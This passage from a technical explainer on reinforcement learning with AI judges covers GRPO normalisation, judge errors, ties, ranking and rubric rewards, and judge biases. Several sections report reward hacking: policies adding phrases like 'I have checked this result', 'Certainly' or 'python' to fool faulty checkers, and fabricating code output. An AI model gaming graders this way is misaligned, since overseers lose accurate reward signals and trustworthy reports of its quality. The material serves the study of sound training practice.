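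How much the first division distorts training is easy to overstate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that it gives prompts with a 7–1 split more weight than evenly divided ones. That holds for the odd one out in the group but not for the group as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with yes-or-no rewards, a group's whole GRPO update is

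$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $k$ is the number of accepted answers, $\bar s_{+}$ is the average gradient direction of the accepted answers and $\bar s_{-}$ that of the rejected ones. The multiplier $\sigma$, the standard deviation with $G$ under the root, is 0.33 for a 7–1 split and 0.5 for an even one, so the even split still counts for more. Without the division the multiplier is $\sigma^2$, or 0.11 and 0.25. Dividing therefore raises the weight of a 7–1 split from 44% to 66% of an even split's.

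Dropping the division protects more against a bias in graded scores. The longer wrong answer above would then get an advantage of 0.09 for its score of 0.3, and 0.61 if it had scored 0.9, so a slight preference would have only a small effect. The drawback is that the judge's scale matters again, and prompts on which the judge spreads its scores widely get more weight.

Results with and without the division are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping it raised scores by 0.06 on average in tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing generally hurt final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. But in Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO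 stalled. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained both ways had nearly identical averages in mathematics (62.9 with GRPO and 63.0 with Dr. GRPO) but scored higher in logic with GRPO (54.3 against 49.0). None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the division when the judge is biased.

### Why random errors mostly slow training down

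A judge with a high false-positive rate can still improve the policy. Suppose its errors are random, meaning that it accepts every right answer with the same probability and every wrong answer with another. The expected reward of a right answer is then the true-positive rate (TPR), and the expected reward of a wrong one is the false-positive rate (FPR). Both have the same average subtracted, so in a large group

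$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma}.$$

The judge from the earlier example accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. When only a tenth of the answers were right, two thirds of its rewards went to wrong ones. The average reward was 0.27, so right answers still scored 0.63 above the baseline on average, and wrong ones 0.07 below it. After dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 1.58, about half of the 3.33 that a perfect judge would produce.

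Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this formula to predict a whole training run. In their simplest model, the share $p$ of wrong answers to a prompt changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the true-positive rate is higher than the false-positive rate, $p$ falls towards zero, and errors affect only how long this takes. If it is lower, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while they corrupted its rewards at random. Accuracy on new problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

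The argument depends on every wrong answer having the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that the 20% of wrong answers the judge accepts are exactly those that end with "I have checked this result", and that the judge accepts any answer with that ending. The true-positive and false-positive rates are still 90% and 20%, but a wrong answer with that ending always earns 1, while a right answer without it earns 0.9 on average. Training makes the ending more common, which pushes the false-positive rate towards 100%. Once every answer has the ending, right and wrong answers earn the same reward and learning stops.

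Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this outcome on purpose by adding known faults to a correct checker. They used it to train two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers that used a certain formatting mark also only delayed training, because the models learned to avoid the mark. Systematically accepting wrong answers was worse. When the checker accepted anything close to the right number, it was passing almost every answer by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off too low.

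When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models opened their answers with the word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but their accuracy stopped short of what clean training achieved. With "python", they began to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial false-positive rate was a poor predictor of collapse, since accuracy could collapse completely even when that rate was very low. In another test, a pattern of errors on one side of the correct number caused collapse, while the same pattern on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it included strictly more errors. Dr. GRPO gave similar results, as one would expect, because leaving out the division doesn't change which answers the checker scores higher.

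Policies don't exploit every systematic fault. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with weak but realistic unit tests, which let some faulty programs through. The faulty programs' share of the rewards didn't grow during training in any of the three model families, and in one it shrank. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated on tasks that could be predicted in advance. The unit tests' faults stayed the same throughout training, but an AI judge reads the whole answer, including any wording that might sway it, so it probably gives the policy more to exploit.

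### Tied groups

When a judge gives every answer in a group the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge accepts each answer with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers ties with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, this is 66%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would tie. The problem can get worse as the policy improves. Niu and colleagues report that late in training, fewer than 40% of prompts still produced both right and wrong answers.

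Larger groups tie less often but take more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt the policy solves half the time needs 11 rollouts to deliver 95% of the update an unlimited group would give, while a prompt it solves 5% of the time needs 69. Another method, DAPO, discards tied groups and samples more prompts to replace them. If the judge is fallible, DAPO also keeps groups whose scores differ only because the judge made a mistake. For example, a group of eight wrong answers would tie under a perfect judge, but it passes the filter if the judge accepts one of them.

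Filtering out tied groups also shifts the baseline. Every remaining group of eight contains at least one success, so its average is at least 0.125, even if the policy solves the prompt only 5% of the time. A right answer then looks less exceptional than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

A judge that gives graded scores produces fewer ties than one that only accepts or rejects, but fewer ties don't necessarily mean better information. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). They trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight answers per question. Two judges, with 3 and 20 billion parameters, marked each answer against a rubric, and a larger model graded the trained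 policies.

Zhang and colleagues measured ties in two ways. The first is the share of pairs within a group that have equal rewards. In a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are tied. The second is the share of groups in which all eight rewards are equal. The example group doesn't count as tied on this second measure, and the policy can still learn from it.

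They first compared marking each criterion true or false with rating it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and fully tied groups in seven. Ratings also produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, seven of the eight with the larger judge but only three of the eight with the smaller one. Yet the larger judge's ratings agreed less well with the reference verdicts of three stronger models than its true-or-false marks did, so higher accuracy on single criteria didn't guarantee a better policy.

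They also tested having the judge mark all the criteria in one call, which saves a lot of computation. This increased the share of fully tied groups in every combination. In the worst case, when the 3-billion-parameter judge marked the larger policy's science answers, the share rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the trained policy's score on held-out science questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494. When given several criteria at once, the small judge marked more of them as met, especially those early and in the middle of the list. The 20-billion-parameter judge was much less affected. Single calls gave the better policy in only 6 of the 16 comparisons.

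Ties cannot be the whole explanation, because two of Zhang and colleagues' policies scored almost the same despite very different tie rates in training. When the larger judge gave verdicts without any explanation on the larger policy's medical answers, 38.8% of groups tied completely, compared with 6.2% when it wrote a critique before each verdict. The resulting policies scored 0.262 and 0.261 on one medical test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other. Giving the verdict first and the critique afterwards produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, although it didn't consistently reduce ties. Many of the differences in the study are also no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

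When eight answers are equally good, a judge is right to score them the same. If it instead gives seven of them a 7 and one an 8, the difference is noise, but GRPO gives the higher-scored answer an advantage of 2.47.

### Ranking rollouts against each other

GRPO uses only differences within a group, so a judge can compare the answers directly. It can compare them in pairs, against one chosen answer from the group (pivot scoring), or several at a time (listwise scoring).

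A judge's mistakes affect these formats differently. When the judge compares all pairs in a group of eight, one wrong comparison changes an answer's win rate by only a seventh. With a pivot, every comparison depends on how the judge rates the chosen answer. If the judge overrates it, the other seven may all lose and the group may come close to a tie. A listwise judge can misplace several answers at once because it ranks them all in one reading.

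Niu and colleagues built a ranking reward model, a listwise judge that reads four answers and predicts their order. For tasks without an answer key, the reward depends only on rank, falling in even steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on writing tasks and tested it on WritingBench. With two conventional reward models, the policy scored 72.88 and 73.12. Converting the same models' scores into ranks raised the results to 73.64 and 74.71. With the ranking reward model, the policy scored 81.33.

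Ranks alone therefore added only 0.8 to 1.6 points, and most of the improvement came from the new judge. This judge differed from the other two in both format and training data, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reading answers side by side from the benefit of the data. The final scores also came from an AI grader, which may share some of the judge's preferences.

On mathematics and logic problems, which have answer keys, Niu and colleagues kept the program's verdict and used ranks to separate answers with the same verdict. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of less than 0.1 that depends on its rank. The method also ranks shorter correct answers above longer ones. The 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 65.9 in mathematics and 64.8 in logic, compared with 62.9 and 54.3 for GRPO. Its output was also about a quarter shorter.

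Ranking limits the effect of an extreme score. If eight answers get evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0, the top one has an advantage of 1.43 however far ahead the judge scored it. But a judge that always puts the longest answer first will still reward length in every group. The top answer also gets the same advantage when all eight are equally bad, because a strict ranking has no ties. Niu and colleagues cap the advantage of wrong answers at 0.001, so the best of eight wrong answers is barely reinforced, but this requires an answer key, which open-ended tasks don't have.

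Ranking answers in subsets introduces other errors. Niu and colleagues used groups of eight but ranked four answers at a time, so the judge never compared answers in different subsets. An average answer therefore ranks higher among three poor ones than among three good ones. Ranking all eight together would avoid this, but the order would be much harder to predict, because eight answers have 40,320 possible orders and four have only 24.

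Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, combined comparison with judges that reason before deciding. They first trained a language model as a judge on cases with verifiable verdicts. The judge then compared several of the policy's rollouts at a time, and its verdicts were used as rewards. Policies trained this way did better than policies trained with conventional reward models or rule-based checkers, both on mathematics and physics problems and on instructions that no program can check. A judge trained on the policy's own rollouts beat judges trained on other models' answers, and it beat a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that was prompted but not trained as a judge. The method adds a second round of reinforcement learning to train the judge, which must also write out its reasoning for every comparison.

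### The case for bringing value models back

All these methods wait until a rollout is finished and then give every token in it the same advantage, so one slip on the last page of a proof can cause all its good steps to lose credit. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) argue that a value model can now assign credit better, and their method, AC2, relies on one much more heavily than PPO does.

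AC2 takes an earlier rollout, cuts it at a random point and has the policy write 16 continuations. On problems where the value model has proved accurate, AC2 usually stops each continuation after 10,000 tokens, and the value model estimates how likely the solution is to succeed from there. Each continuation's advantage is its estimate minus the average of the 16 estimates, so AC2 still compares continuations within a group. On all other problems, the continuations run to the end and a judge grades them. The value model is the policy's own network with a different prompt, and it outputs a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When the policy has solved the problem before, the value model also sees that solution.

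In tests on olympiad proofs with a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO's score peaked at 18.50%. AC2 passed that score using 2.5 times less computation to generate text, and peaked at 20.57%. This result depended on using the value model's estimates only when they were likely to be reliable. AC2 uses the estimates for a problem only after the value model has been accurate both on recent problems overall and on that problem, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. When Wen and colleagues removed the checks on individual problems, the score fell from 13.56% to 13.10% within ten steps, while a similar run that kept them scored 15.33% at that point. These checks require repeated passes over the same problems, which is a limitation when new problems are plentiful.

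Errors in this value model do more harm than errors in PPO's. A baseline error that is the same for every answer cancels out, but AC2 uses the value model to score each continuation separately, so a bias toward confident-sounding proofs would remain in the comparison, just as a judge's would. The value model also learns from an AI judge, which graded the finished proofs during training without a reference solution or a rubric for the problem. If the judge accepted a flawed proof, the value model learned to predict success for similar ones, and the flawed proof could later serve as the example of a correct solution.

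## Do models get better when trained on AI grades?

Models often get better when trained on AI grades. In several experiments, people clearly preferred the trained model to the same model before that training. Many other reported gains are based on scores from the judge used in training, or from a similar model, and deserve less weight.

### AI labels against human labels

The Constitutional AI experiment mixed AI comparisons with human ones, so it couldn't show how well AI labels work alone. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human labels directly. They trained two policies for each task in nearly the same way, but one policy's reward model learned from human preferences and the other's from the preferences of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning.

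Human raters compared each trained model's summaries of Reddit posts with the baseline's. They preferred the summaries from the model trained on AI labels 71% of the time, and those from the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two trained models was statistically significant, and raters split about evenly when they compared the two directly. On prompts that could draw out harmful answers, raters judged 88% of the AI-label model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label model and 64% for the baseline.

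Both trained policies beat the baseline partly because they wrote longer summaries, at a little over 160 characters against 132. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the win rates for summaries fell to 59% and 61%, still about equal for the two kinds of label.

PaLM 2 agreed with people about which summary was better 78% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. This comparison favours PaLM 2, because it was tested only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted human preferences for summaries less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%), yet the policies trained with the two reward models tied. A judge's agreement with people is therefore only a rough guide to how useful it will be in training.

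Lee and colleagues also had a small version of PaLM 2 score each answer during training, with no reward model. In 60% of comparisons, raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small model's labels. The training pipelines for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 also take rewards directly from a language model. PaLM 2 is long out of date, and AI feedback has since expanded from preference labels to rubric-based rewards for tasks without checkable answers, according to Lambert.

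### What a rubric adds

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested those rewards in medicine and science, with about 20,000 training questions in each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge to rate 16 rollouts per question. In the most successful version, the judge read a rubric written for the question and gave each rollout one overall rating from 1 to 10. In the simplest baseline, it gave the rating without a rubric.

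The rubrics produced relative gains over that baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They did only slightly better than a stronger baseline, in which the judge compared each rollout with a reference answer.

A further experiment trained policies on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations:

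| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a reference | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, made from a reference | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by almost eight points. Replacing the reference with a rubric that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer added only 0.3 points, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better. When the model could see a reference answer, its rubrics were about as useful as the human ones. So AI could do much of the rubric writing and grading, but the policy learned more when the rubrics drew on a trusted answer.

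The two main results had different graders. On GPQA-Diamond, a program extracted the chosen option, with GPT-4o as a fallback when it couldn't find one. On HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4o-mini, which was also the training judge, decided whether each answer met them. *Health-SCORE* (2026) recommends physician-written criteria to avoid circular evaluation, and cites a check on 60,896 examples in which GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is weaker evidence for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which the check didn't cover.

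### Why the final grader matters

Suppose a judge's score for an answer $y$ is $J(y) = q(y) + b(y)$, where $q$ is the answer's real quality and $b$ is the judge's error. Training raises $J$ without distinguishing between the two parts. If the same judge also grades the final test, the measured gain is

$$\Delta J = \Delta q + \Delta b.$$

Training favours answers that the judge overrates, so $\Delta b$ will usually be positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training judge's average score rises by 0.10, of which 0.06 comes from better answers and 0.04 from a confident tone that the judge overrates. A person indifferent to tone would find a gain of 0.06, and a related model with half the bias towards that tone would give a gain of 0.08. Testing on new questions doesn't remove the inflation, because the policy uses the same tone on them.

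People and programs also make errors, but training hasn't taught the policy to exploit them. An unrelated AI judge has the same advantage as long as its errors differ from the training judge's.

Models' tastes may not differ much, even between companies. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol compared sections of academic papers by human experts with versions by the two models. The judges preferred the models' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Other evidence suggests that models from one family don't always share a taste. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked judges which of two stories was better, and found that post-training barely shifted their preferences towards the predictable writing typical of their own family.

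In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) checked one training run with three graders. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow detailed instructions, and Gemini 3 Flash graded each rollout against about seven expert-written criteria. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell.

On 81 held-out prompts, the same judge scored the best of ten checkpoints at 0.795, up from 0.756 before training. Perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. Answers became a third shorter, so padding can't explain the gain. But Rao and Callison-Burch picked the checkpoint using these same prompts, which tends to exaggerate the improvement because the best of ten noisy scores is partly due to luck.

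When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh answers from both models, the gain was 0.023 instead of 0.039 and wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.24$). The third grader was IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as rules about punctuation. The trained model did at least as well as before on eight of IFEval's nine instruction types, but the overall change wasn't significant either ($p = 0.28$). The results from all three graders suggest a modest improvement, but the run was too small to establish one.

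### Gains that people confirmed

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, so its only advantage over the initial policy was access to a rubric that another model had extracted from a published paper on the same problem. The policy never had access to the rubric.

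Twenty-five machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the earlier plan for two. The average rating of the plans rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10 after training.

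The experts liked the trained model's plans less for clarity of execution (preferred 43.7% of the time) and feasibility (36.4%), because the plans had become more complicated. The training judge's scores for cost and effort nevertheless rose during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that wasn't used for rewards, fell. Goel and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100 because after about step 120 the training judge's overall scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them.

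They also trained models on plans for medicine and other sciences. Three frontier models did the final grading, and their grades showed relative gains of 12–22%. This is weaker support because the majority verdict of these models agreed only modestly with the human consensus on the machine learning plans (a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result in medicine. Gemini 3.5 Flash practised consultations with simulated patients. One patient has swollen lips caused by lisinopril, but calls the drug "a blood pressure pill" unless asked directly for its name. After each consultation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the true diagnosis and graded the conversation and the paperwork.

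Board-certified clinicians compared the trained and untrained agents on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained agent overall in 87.6% of cases and its management plan in 75.3%. On the training rubric, the share of deliberately misleading cases in which the agent missed a warning sign fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. Liévin and colleagues say that such rubric scores mainly show that the agent learned what training rewarded, and they treat the outside tests as their main evidence. By the same rubric, the trained agent still failed to ask a critical question in 43.5% of the misleading cases, and it has not yet been shown to work with real patients.

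*ConRub-Med* (2026) had two medical experts rate its AI-written criteria, but it used benchmarks rather than experts to evaluate the trained model. The model ranked first among open-weight models on six of the nine benchmarks.

A training judge can favor the model it trained more than human readers do. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. In a blinded comparison, readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's and rated them about level with those of a Qwen model three times larger. Gemini 3 Flash's own comparisons gave the trained model an Elo rating of 1419 and the larger model 1285, which means the trained model would win about 68% of direct comparisons between the two.

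The improvement also didn't come from the judge alone. Rajendhran and colleagues added a human-written story to each group of rollouts, and the policy learned from that story too.

The evidence for research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, comes from benchmarks. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent using AI-written rubrics and an AI judge. On three benchmarks, graded by their official procedures, the agent matched the best earlier open systems with about a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) added multiple-choice tests, where a judge's preferences about writing style matter far less. Their agents also beat the comparison models on these tests, after training on 1,000 to 3,000 examples, compared with 25,000 for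 one of the rival systems.

### How AI grades compare with the alternatives

| | Human labels | AI grades | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $0.67 per pair of summaries in 2023 | About $0.06 per pair in 2023; about $0.001 per rollout in Rao and Callison-Burch's run | Very little per answer, once someone has supplied the answer or tests |
| Speed | 45 minutes allotted per pair of research plans | Fast enough to grade every story in a 48-hour training run | As fast as the program runs |
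| Coverage | Anything the labeller understands | Anything the judge can read, though a rubric or reference helps | Only results that a program can check |
| Consistency | 73–77% agreement between people on summaries | PaLM 2's largest version chose the same position in 18% of pairs after the order was swapped; its smallest did so in 56% | The same verdict every time, even when it is wrong |

The 2023 prices come from Lee and colleagues, and their AI price covers judging each pair in both orders. The newer figure is a judge bill of about $12 divided by some 12,800 rollouts. Longer answers cost more to grade, but Rajendhran and colleagues still paid only about $60 for judging in a run that needed about $400 of computing.

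A program is usually a better grader than an AI judge when it can check the result, and an AI judge can grade the rest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that used verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both human and AI labels, the resulting policy did no better than one trained on human labels alone. They suggest other combinations, such as training on cheap AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers. They still consider carefully trained human experts the gold standard for assigning preferences in medicine, law and employment.

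## How accurate are AI judges, and which biases do they have?

On many tasks, an AI judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but its mistakes follow patterns. Judges tend to favour long, tidy and confident answers, and some favour whichever answer they read first. Judges also often misjudge answers to questions they couldn't solve themselves. These patterns matter for training because comparing answers within a group cancels errors that affect every answer equally, but not a preference for one kind of answer.

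### Agreement with people

The simplest test gives a judge answers that people have already labelled and counts how often the verdicts match. The raw percentage can flatter a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each side says yes. The judge in the earlier example was right 84% of the time when 400 of 1,000 answers were correct, and 81% when only 100 were. Chance alone would give 50% and 68%, so its kappa drops from 0.68 to 0.40.

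In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, labelled how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Each matched about 82% of 320 human labels, with a kappa of 0.67. Both did worst at labelling the outcome of the disputed claim, where the two human annotators also agreed least.

When people disagree, their labels can't show whether a judge is right. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports an extreme case from astronomy, in which people and five models decided whether research questions were "substantially resolved". The models' agreement with a professional annotation team ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, about the same as that team's agreement with a non-expert, but two frontier models from different companies agreed with each other at 0.60. Those two models may have interpreted the task in a similar way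 that differed from how the people interpreted it.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy, especially if the judges are related. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four judges tried to identify the step at which an agent's attempt went wrong. All four picked the same step in only 8 of 70 attempts. The judges came from two lineages, one of which tended to blame early steps and the other late ones. Their four verdicts were therefore roughly equivalent to two independent opinions.

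### Benchmarks and altered answers

Judges are most accurate when they have a correct answer to compare with. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several on VerifyBench, a human-annotated benchmark for this task. OpenAI's o1 gave the right verdict 95.7% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 95.0%. On a harder version, they scored 88.8% and 85.3%. A rule-based program for checking mathematics scored 67.0% on the first version and 76.0% on the harder one, partly because the benchmark also includes multiple-choice and text answers.

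Choosing the better of two open-ended answers is harder. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs for which people had already stated a preference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each agreed with people on about 84% of pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B on 76%. Some benchmarks, including JudgeBench, show each pair in both orders and mark the judge correct only if it picks the better answer both times. Random guessing then scores 25% rather than 50%, so Qwen3-8B's 45% on JudgeBench is well above chance.

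A judge can also score well on a benchmark by using shortcuts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets from the surface form of the answers alone, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversations. RewardBench tries to control for length by never letting the better answer be the longer one, so the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of its pairs, and a judge that prefers short answers beats chance.

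Experimenters can test a judge for bias by altering an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. It should change if the edit makes a right answer wrong, but not if the edit leaves the answer's quality the same. Most studies of bias make only edits that preserve quality. Chen and colleagues made both kinds, using claims that might go further than the evidence supports, and had people decide which edits changed the correct verdict. They set each judge's cut-off so that it kept at least 90% of its verdicts under irrelevant edits. On average, the seven judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts under those edits, but changed them for only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct verdict.

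The judges caught edits that widened a claim's scope about 12 percentage points more often than edits that made the claim stronger. For example, if a study finds that a method may improve performance in one river basin, the first kind of edit extends the claim to all basins, while the second says the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. A judge with this weakness could reward a policy for sounding surer than its evidence allows, even if length and formatting never affected its verdicts.

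### Order, length, formatting and tone

Zhou and colleagues altered pairs of answers to test judges for 12 biases. For most stylistic biases, a model rewrote the worse answer to include the feature being tested and rewrote the better answer to remove it. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. The table gives the percentage of a judge's initially correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

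| Bias | Change to the pair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Better answer moves from first to second | 9.6 | 9.1 | 25.4 | 45.8 |
| Length | Worse answer becomes the wordier one | 11.2 | 30.5 | 13.0 | 41.2 |
| Formatting | Worse answer gets headings, bold type and the like | 22.1 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 22.4 |
| Confident tone | Worse answer sounds more certain | 5.9 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 17.7 |
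| Agreement with the user | Worse answer agrees with or flatters the user | 8.1 | 14.8 | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| Popularity | Prompt says most people prefer the worse answer | 19.5 | 8.8 | 22.6 | 21.7 |

Order strongly affects Qwen3-8B's verdicts. It chose the better answer in 86.4% of pairs when that answer came first, but it chose correctly in both orders in only about 47% of pairs. Kimi K2's 25.4% matters because Moonshot had K2 compare its own answers in pairs during training. Conventional reward models avoid order bias because they score each answer separately, but they share the other biases. A recent one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, lost 22.2% of its correct verdicts to formatting and 12.5% to length.

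A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show how susceptible it is to these biases. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with people on 83.0% and 83.1% of unaltered pairs, but across the biases tested, one lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23.3%.

A judge with low confidence in its verdicts on close pairs will change some of them, in both directions, whenever the wording changes, so not every correct verdict that becomes wrong is due to bias. Over all 12 tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Much of this change looks like inconsistency. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a real bias, as 1,087 of its correct verdicts became wrong and 118 wrong ones became right, lowering its accuracy from 69.1% to 47.6%.

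The length figures also need careful interpretation, because the test changes both answers in the way most likely to mislead a judge. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of 21 judges, covering about 541,000 judgements, that found negligible length bias in all of them. The two results may both be right, since length may rarely decide an ordinary comparison but still mislead a judge when a person or a training process produces answers that are wordy and wrong.

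Zhou and colleagues also tested whether identity affects a verdict by opening the better answer with a phrase such as "I am a woman". When the phrase mentioned race, o4-mini lost 25.5% of its correct verdicts and one reward model lost 55.0%. This could reflect prejudice, but a judge might also mark down an answer about arithmetic because the phrase is irrelevant. Testing a neutral but equally irrelevant sentence would help to separate these explanations.

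### Questions the judge can't answer

Style matters less when an answer is plainly right or wrong, but the judge must then be able to determine which it is. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions. One is about the 2023 expense for telephones leased for two years from 1 April 2023, with payments of \$3,000 at the start and \$9,000 after each year of the lease. The payments total \$21,000, or \$10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is \$7,875. A judge that wrongly treats the \$3,000 paid in 2023 as the expense will reject the correct answer and accept \$3,000.

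Experts then marked 1,200 answers by six models, to these questions and to 40 from MT-Bench. Five of the models also acted as judges. Krumdick and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly itself with its verdicts on questions it had got wrong. The results for GPT-4o, in kappa, were:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Two answers, question solved | Two answers, not solved | One answer, question solved | One answer, not solved |
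|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o was a poor judge of answers to questions it couldn't solve. Writing its own answer first made its verdicts worse, because it then compared other answers with its own mistake. Giving it an expert's answer removed most of the difference between questions it could and couldn't solve. With an expert's answer, even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 could give better verdicts than GPT-4o did without one.

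A reference answer helps a judge because it is correct, and it doesn't have to come from a person. Across all five judges, on questions GPT-4o had solved, agreement with the experts was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with the experts' answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had checked them. With references altered to be wrong, agreement fell to 0.21. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions were incorrect or had faulty reasoning.

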